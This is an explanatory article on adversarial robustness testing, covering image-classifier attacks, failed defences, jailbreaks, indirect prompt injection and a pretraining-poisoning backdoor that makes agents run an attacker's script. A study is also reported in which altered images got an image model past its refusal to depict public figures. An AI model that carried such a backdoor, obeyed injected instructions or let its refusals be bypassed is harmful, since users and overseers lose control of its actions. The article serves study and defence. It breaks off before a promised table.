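# Adversarial robustness testing of AI systems and the recording of their known vulnerabilities

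## What does it mean to test an AI system against an adversary?

Adversarial robustness testing is the search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The tester plays an opponent with something to gain, such as a spammer who wants to get an email past a filter or a user who wants a chatbot to give instructions that its developer has trained it to refuse. The work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. The field began with spam filters in the early 2000s, moved to image classifiers about ten years later, and now deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. When the target is a language model or a whole product, practitioners usually call the testing red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and report what they got the system to do.

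### Average accuracy and the worst case

The usual way to test a classifier is to run it on a few thousand examples that were not in its training data and count the right answers. This gives a fair estimate of how often the classifier will be right about inputs that turn up by chance. But attackers try different inputs until they find one that works and then use it, so the classifier's accuracy on other inputs does not protect it.

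Random testing is also bad at finding such inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. Someone who can search for the failure needs to find it only once, but a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails.

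Changes chosen to mislead a classifier can do far more harm than random noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this with handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, yet 51% were still classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 0% when they instead made changes about one-sixteenth as strong, chosen to mislead the particular classifier.

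Choosing a product by its clean accuracy can mean choosing the one that performs worse under attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) plots the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers as an attack grows stronger. The one that starts out more accurate declines faster and ends up less accurate than the other.

A robustness test therefore measures the worst case around each test input, and only then takes the average:

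average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here f is the model, x is an input and y is its correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and D measures the distance between the original input and the altered one, x′. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. An altered input that the model gets wrong is an *adversarial example*. Testers mostly report a simpler, related measure called *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack within the budget.

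A few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average, but Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the true worst case (the "max") is usually intractable. Testers therefore run an attack and record the worst result it finds. If the attack is weak, the model looks more robust than it is.

### What a threat model states

To check a claim that a model is robust, we need to know what kind of attacker it is supposed to resist. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources they have. Without one, Carlini and colleagues write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable", because the defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, or a critic can refute the claim by replacing the whole image.

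An adversary may want the system to give any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer. A malware author, for example, only wants the system to classify malicious files as harmless.

The changes an attacker is allowed to make depend on the type of input. For images, the standard rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, but the program must still do its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change rule for images is a poor match for real threats. They defend it as a minimum test because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, although passing does little to show that it would withstand them.

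Researchers most often leave out the limit on the attacker's resources. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses three headings, *knowledge*, *constraints* and *computational effort*, and the last covers computing time. In practice, the number of queries, money and days of skilled work belong there too. This limit on resources is separate from ε, which caps the change to the input.

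A full threat model might specify that the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, has its weights, may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, and may compute for an hour per image. Changing any of these terms changes what the resulting score measures. For that reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

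Knowledge comes down mainly to access, and there are three levels of it.

| The attacker has | What that allows |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Computing, for every input value at once, which way to move it to do the most harm |
| Output scores, such as "cat 0.83, dog 0.11" | Making small changes, watching the scores move, and estimating the gradient from that |
| Outputs alone: a label, or a chatbot's reply | Learning only whether an attempt worked, and searching from there |

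The top row is *white-box* access, and the other two are *black-box*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a grey-box range for attackers who know, for example, a model's architecture but not its weights. According to the same taxonomy, an attacker with only black-box access can still defeat a classifier using recent methods that need relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

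White-box testing follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that defenders should assume the opponent knows how the system works, because secrets leak. This can look unfair to the defender, since few outsiders hold the weights of a commercial model, but a defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with less, and the reverse is not true. White-box results describe the worst case, however, and real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

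### A worked example

Why should tiny changes matter so much? The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score means "cat", a negative one "dog". Suppose the attacker wants to push the score down and may change each value by ε. The best move is to lower every value whose weight is positive and raise every value whose weight is negative. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

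ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is ε times the number of inputs times their average absolute weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Changing one value by ε then shifts the score by about 0.00004 on average. Changing every value by ε, each in the direction that lowers the "cat" score, lowers it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, that is enough to take an image from 95% "cat" to 5% "cat" without visibly changing any pixel.

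Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and a coin toss sets the direction of each change, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the argument that the possible shift in a model's output grows with image size even if ε stays fixed. The paper tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under attack, the error rate rose to 99%. The attack used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a visible change, though people can still read the digits. It needed such a large ε because the images have only 784 pixels, so there are far fewer small changes to add up than in a larger image.

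Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Attacks built on that assumption work, though it may not be the whole explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival account, that models rely on features that have little to do with human perception. Eleven years after the linear argument, Rando, Zhang and colleagues still wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field had struggled to understand fully why these weaknesses exist.

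### The first adversarial examples

Biggio and Roli date the subject to 2004 and call it a misconception that it began, as many papers say, with the discovery that neural networks have this weakness. In 2004, two groups of researchers showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a message past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable. Spammers were already doing this by hand, misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside pictures.

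Researchers made the step from tricks to a general method twice in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented that year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that mark the objects inside a file. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attack was limited to adding objects, which it chose using the gradient. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear detector almost every time. The researchers then replaced the attacker's knowledge of the detector with 100 sample files and the detector's verdicts on them. They used these to train a copy of the detector, and attacks developed on the copy got past the original nearly as often.

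Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in neural networks that recognise images, and coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

More surprisingly, they found that examples made for one network could also fool another. Two digit-reading networks of different sizes each made no errors on their training images. Examples made for the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller one, and examples made for the smaller caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger, while stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Although the transfer was inconsistent, it meant that an attacker could develop examples on one model and use them against another.

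### Poisoning, backdoors and extraction

All these attacks happen when a finished model is in use and the attacker controls its input. The NIST taxonomy separates them from attacks on training. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters some of the training examples. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input and act normally otherwise.

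In *model extraction*, which also happens at use time, the attacker sends queries to work out the model's weights or architecture, or to build a working copy. It is often a first step toward other attacks, since a good copy gives an outsider something close to white-box access.

Backdoors are an extreme example of the limits of ordinary testing. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Much of the poison looked like routine technical notes, and it taught the models to associate file paths containing a certain company's name with a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The researchers then trained the models further, on clean data only, to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

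The backdoor survived, and when a request contained such a path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, it did so on only 10.5%. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and their benchmark scores stayed within a point of a clean model's, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to suspect anything.

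An attacker may not have to plant a share as large as 0.1%, which is a great deal of text for one person. The largest model still issued the command on some prompts when the share was 200 times smaller. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, needed just 250 documents to install a cruder backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

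From here on the subject is attacks at use time, against models whose training nobody has tampered with.

### Terms for attacks on language models

The threat model is looser for language models than for image classifiers, because the attacker may usually type anything instead of only making small changes to pixels. Success is also harder to define. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but a person or model, called the *judge*, has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues count this among the reasons why progress has become difficult to measure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal.

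A *safeguard* is any technical measure meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output or banning accounts. One common kind is a *safety classifier*, a separate model that flags or blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards against harmful output. As a harmless analogy, suppose a developer has told an AI homework tutor never to give final answers. A pupil asks it to mark an imaginary classmate's worksheet, and the tutor gives the answers in its corrections. A *universal jailbreak* is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The pupil's trick would be the tutor's equivalent if it worked on most algebra questions.

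In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the model reads, so the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker, as in a jailbreak. For example, a person might ask an assistant to compare reviews of five cafés, and the assistant might rank one café first because its owner had slipped in a line telling any AI system to do so. Vassilev and colleagues describe the underlying flaw as data and instructions reaching a language model through the same channel. They call this kind of prompt injection "indirect" and use "direct" for instructions that users type in themselves. Here, "prompt injection" alone means the indirect kind.

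Researchers use shared test sets to compare results. HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks and defences, and AgentDojo is a test environment in which AI agents do office tasks while reading injected instructions. People who find a vulnerability in a product usually practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay.

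How the tester chooses the attacks matters just as much. A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks collected before anyone examines the defence, like trying a new spam filter on last year's spam. It is easy to run and repeat. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester studies the defence and designs or tunes the attack to beat it. For example, a tester who learns that the filter looks for the word "lottery" writes "l0ttery" instead. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence must survive non-adaptive attacks, but they consider a test against such attacks "of very limited utility".

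In the PDF experiments of 2013, for example, neural networks falsely appeared much safer than the linear detectors because the plain gradient attack stalled after a few steps on most files. The networks' scores were so flat in places that the gradient did not show which way to search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the legitimate ones, the search could move again, and files that had seemed reliably caught began to evade detection.

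## How are image classifiers attacked in tests?

Tests of image classifiers mostly use a few search algorithms. Most of these need white-box access because they follow the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each value in the image increases.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

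Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method along with their linear argument. On a linear classifier, it is the attack from the worked example above, and it finds the exact worst case. On a neural network, it relies on the slope at the original image staying the same across the whole budget. The attack often works. One of their digit-reading networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

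But a network that withstands the one-step attack may withstand few others. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks on images altered by this attack with a large ε. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the attack produces, but showed no robustness to attacks that took several steps.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

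Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its value in the original image, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. Pixel values must also stay within the range of a valid image. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget, runs for a fixed number of steps, and then restarts from another random point. The attack succeeds on an image if any run produces a wrong label.

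A toy example shows why the extra steps help. Take an image with two pixels, each of which the attacker may change by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, and call the two changes u and v. Suppose that the classifier's "cat" score minus its "dog" score is

20 − 2u − v + uv/4

so the answer is "cat" as long as this number is positive. Its gradient is (−2 + v/4, −1 + u/4), and the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the number.

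At the original image the gradient is (−2, −1), so raising either pixel helps. The fast gradient sign method raises both by 8 and gets 20 − 16 − 8 + 16 = 12, which is still "cat". Each change works on its own, but together they partly cancel. PGD with a step of 5, starting from the original image for simplicity, goes like this:

| Step | Gradient before the step | (u, v) after the step | (u, v) after projection | Score |
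|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0) | 20 |
| 1 | (−2, −1) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 11.25 |
| 2 | (−0.75, +0.25) | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (−2, +1) | (13, −5) | (8, −5) | −1 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the search lowers that pixel instead of raising it. By the third step, the classifier labels the image "dog".

The same search can get stuck. If it starts at (−6, 7), the first step and projection take it to (−1, 8), where the score is 12. With v at 8, changing u doesn't affect the score, and the gradient keeps pushing v against its limit. Testers use restarts because a new starting point will help where more steps won't.

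Mądry and colleagues tested how often the search gets stuck like this in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, and none reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, but noted that isolated points with higher loss might still exist.

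A robust accuracy means little without the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. With an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On a similar network for handwritten digits, running PGD from twenty starting points instead of one, with 100 steps from each, lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

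### The smallest change that works

The attacks so far test a fixed budget: is there an error within ε or not? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c × g(x + δ)

where δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖² its squared size, and g a penalty for failing:

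g(x′) = max( highest score among the other classes − score of the target class, 0 )

The scores are *logits*, the network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. If "cat" scores 9 and the target, "dog", scores 6, the penalty is 3. Once "dog" has the highest score, the penalty is zero and the attack only has to reduce the size of the change.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty. If c is too small, the change stays too small to reach the target label, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than it needs to be. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the search with different values of c, using binary search to find the smallest one that worked. They also wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w. This keeps the image valid without clipping, which can leave the search stuck where the gradient is zero.

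Of the seven penalties compared, the best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the standard training loss that earlier attacks had mostly used. With the best penalty, the attack could change the label of some photographs by altering only the last bit of each pixel value, a difference nobody can see.

Which change is smallest depends on the measure of distance, and Carlini and Wagner built a version of the attack for each of three measures. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Altering a few pixels can therefore be a small change under L0 but a large one under L∞. The budgets above are all L∞ budgets.

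A minimum-change attack takes more computation than a short PGD run, but its results give robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes found for five images are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 steps of brightness, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 2, 40% at a budget of 8 and 20% at a budget of 10. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget ε gives a robustness curve, and a fixed-budget test measures one point on it.

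### Attacks without gradients

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Square Attack*, needs only the classifier's scores. It tries to lower the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

or the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. When the margin goes below zero, the classifier is wrong. In each round the algorithm chooses a square patch at a random position, changes its values as far as the budget allows, and queries the classifier again. If the margin has fallen it keeps the change, and otherwise it throws the change away. The squares shrink as the search goes on, according to a fixed schedule that *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes. Squares suit networks that process an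 image through small square filters.

This method is little more than organised guessing, yet Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it sometimes beat attacks with full access to the gradient. It doesn't use gradients, so it also works on networks whose gradients are useless.

When the classifier returns only a label, the tester cannot measure the margin. The tester can instead start with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, move it towards the original in small steps, and keep only the steps that leave the label wrong. This usually takes many more queries than an attack that uses the margin.

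Testers can instead build the examples on another model and hope that they transfer, but this can make a network look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under seven steps of PGD run directly on it. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the images. It was 86.0%, only slightly below its accuracy on clean images, when they made the images on a version that had only had ordinary training.

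### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks have so many settings that researchers can easily test their own defence with an attack that happens to fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that testers don't have to tune. A defence counts as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

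The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. This addresses a common problem with plain PGD, where a badly chosen step size makes the search level off early.

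The second runs the same search with a different loss. Cross-entropy goes flat when a network is very sure of its answer, and the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. A network can get into this state just by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which changes none of its answers. Croce and Hein's replacement, the *difference of logits ratio*, is

−(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

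where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the cross-entropy search left 79.7% and this one left 41.2%.

The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it, again for nine target classes. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries, included for networks whose gradients are too unreliable for the other three attacks.

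Results for four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, at a budget of about 8/255, show why it is useful to test with a variety of attacks. Networks A, B and C come from 2020 papers on defences. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Network | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
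| A | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| B | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy search would have thought network A almost invulnerable. On network C, FAB failed on every image, and the attack without gradients did best. The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on the network of Mądry and colleagues, which fits that group's conjecture about PGD. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten points. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, to which researchers should add others.

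RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under the AutoAttack battery, at one fixed budget for each measure of distance (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*). Under L∞, the usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Because every model faces the same attacks at the same budget, the scores can be compared, which is seldom true of figures from separate papers.

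### Is one budget enough?

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed ranking models by the whole robustness curve. They began with seven minimum-change algorithms, some of which handle only certain distance measures, and added variants with random restarts and chosen target classes. For each distance measure, a greedy procedure then built a set of attacks by repeatedly allocating queries where they improved the result most. It stopped at a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query.

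The researchers chose the sets using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. For each network, they compared an attack's curve with the best that the whole pool of attacks could achieve, which counted as 100%. Under L2, the 12,000-query set averaged 99.6% and AutoAttack 97.1%. Under L∞, the averages were 99.6% and 99.2%, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers had to build AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and drawing straight lines between the results, so the smaller gaps deserve some caution.

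At the standard L∞ budget, AutoAttack was slightly stronger than the new set of attacks, which matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 networks and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under L2, the new set was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13, and it lowered one ImageNet network's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%.

The rankings are stronger evidence against using a single budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. The network that ranked first under L∞ fell into the bottom half under the other three distance measures. A leaderboard position therefore describes how a network ranks at one budget and under one distance measure. The new sets can't simply replace AutoAttack, though, because they contain only gradient attacks and could badly overrate models like Network C above.

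In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a smaller study from August, Durgule (2026) examined whether the path of an attack reveals anything that the final score does not. He trained three versions of a small network on pictures of clothing. One was trained only on clean images, and the other two on a mix of clean and attacked images, with ε at 0.1 of the brightness range for one and 0.2 for the other. He then ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images per model and recorded the loss, the gradient's direction and the step at which the label first changed.

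| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacks at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Attacks at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss followed nearly the same path in the two attack-trained models, ending at 0.39 in one and 0.44 in the other. Durgule concludes that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, and cites the gap of 60 points at ε = 0.2. But the paths he analysed came from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models are about equally robust, so similar curves are to be expected. His more useful result is that the gradient kept its direction from one step to the next much better in the model that later collapsed. The average similarity at the first step was 0.76 in that model and 0.20 in the other, where 1 means the same direction. A smooth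 attack path is therefore a poor sign of robustness. The table also supports the argument for reporting curves across attack budgets, since the middle model looks fine at one budget and nearly worthless at twice that budget.

### Beyond laboratory images

All these tests alter a digital file and pass it straight to the classifier. A change to a physical object also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers for a stop sign by optimising them over many views of it. The stickers were visible but looked like ordinary graffiti. They made a road-sign classifier give the researchers' chosen wrong label in every image from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of video frames shot from a moving car. The researchers tested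 only a classifier, not a full driving system.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues answer critics who had asked for years why anyone would need an invisible change to an image when cruder tricks work as well. People now ask AI assistants whether a photograph is real or which product to buy, and they assume the assistant sees the same picture they do. An invisible change makes that assumption false without the user noticing.

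The researchers had no access to the assistants' weights. They used CLIP models, which are publicly available and turn images and texts into lists of numbers (*embeddings*) so that a picture and its description end up close together. With ordinary PGD, they looked for

the x′ that maximises Σ similarity( f(x′), f(target) ), with no value changed by more than ε

where the sum runs over several CLIP models and the target is another image or a phrase. They ran 15,000 steps, usually with an ε of 8/255, and gave the results to commercial and open assistants, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

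In one experiment, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, to resemble the phrase "fake news". They then asked six models, five times each, whether the pictures were authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview did so in all of them. In another experiment, they altered portraits of ten celebrities to resemble one another, making 90 images, and found it much easier to hide an identity than to replace it with a chosen one. The four models that named people failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in only 22% to 54%.

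The attack also got past rules on what a model may draw. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to show a public figure smoking a cigar by a pool. After the researchers altered the photographs to resemble AI-generated faces, it accepted 86 of 100 requests, and most of the pictures they checked still showed the public figure.

Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target images by hand, so the rates don't predict results for random pairs. A real attacker can also choose carefully, and can try several versions before posting one. The attack worked much less often with smaller budgets, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the intended celebrity. At 8/255, an attentive person can sometimes see the noise. Printed words also made the attack harder. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every model because the models could read the text,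 and pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255.

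## Why did most defences of classifiers fail, and which have held up?

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later work showed to be ineffective. Most of these classifiers had never been robust. Their designers had tested them with attacks that could not work on them, and mistook the attacks' failure for robustness. Much of the evidence comes from three re-evaluations, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020.

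### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some were additional neural networks trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Others looked for statistical anomalies, or checked whether the label stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed. Several detected nearly all adversarial examples made with older attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

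Carlini and Wagner first ran their own minimum-change attack without adjusting it to the detectors, and six of the ten proved much weaker than their designers had believed. One detector, which examined the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. It caught 81% of the images from this attack, and only by also rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

They then attacked the classifier and the detector together. Where the detector was a separate network, they merged the two into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

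(detector's score + 1) × highest score among the ordinary classes

The detector's score is positive when it flags an image. If the top ordinary class scores 10, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class 15, so it wins, while a detector score of −0.2 gives it 8, so the ordinary label stands. An image that the merged classifier labels "dog" has therefore fooled both networks. On handwritten digits, attacking the merged classifier worked every time against one of the detectors, with changes only about 13% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

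The same trick did worse against a detector that switched off random parts of the network and flagged any image whose label kept changing; the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. So Carlini and Wagner fixed several random settings of the network and searched for an image that all of them labelled wrongly. Of these attacks, 98% got through. They rated this detector the best of the ten because on CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, though people still couldn't see them.

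One detector failed because it relied on a quirk of the images it was first tested on. It used principal component analysis, which breaks images down into their main patterns of variation, and it separated natural digits from altered ones very well. It could do so because the digit images have black borders, which attacks tend to brighten slightly. On colour photographs the difference disappeared.

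### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their method withstood white-box attackers, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences depended on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they spoiled the gradient that attacks follow but left the classifier easy to fool. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one in part.

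A defence can disrupt the gradient by including a step, such as rounding, that has no useful slope. It can transform the image at random, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. It can also put the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows extremely large during backpropagation.

The standard remedy for a step without a slope is to replace it with a smooth approximation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the image. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both round to 96. The gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has nothing to follow. But the rounded image g(x) is close to the original x, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing:

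∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

The attack puts the image through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies it to the original. After a few steps in the same direction, the pixel passes 104 and its rounded value jumps to 112. If the part of the defence that lacks a useful gradient changes the image a lot, the attacker replaces it with a similar smooth function, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues called this *backward pass differentiable approximation*. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them.

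For random defences the remedy is to average. The gradient from a single run describes a version of the classifier that the attacker will probably never meet again. The attack therefore draws several random transformations t₁, …, tₙ at every step and follows the mean:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

This is called *expectation over transformation*. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% against a defence that dropped neurons at random.

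The table compares the robustness that some of the designers measured for their defences with what remained under later attacks. The second and third rows are for ImageNet and the others for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' own tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
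| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 47% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had considered an attack that accounted for many random settings, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging across settings made the attack practical. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

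Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison when used by itself. Adding the pixel encoding in the first row lowered accuracy by 20 points. The encoding weakened the attack used to generate the training images, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

Designers took the criticism seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers on defences tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The group chose thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and bypassed all of them with existing techniques. The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what kind of attack their own defence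 called for.

Here are five of the thirteen, all on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 8/255, except for the ensemble, where it is 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

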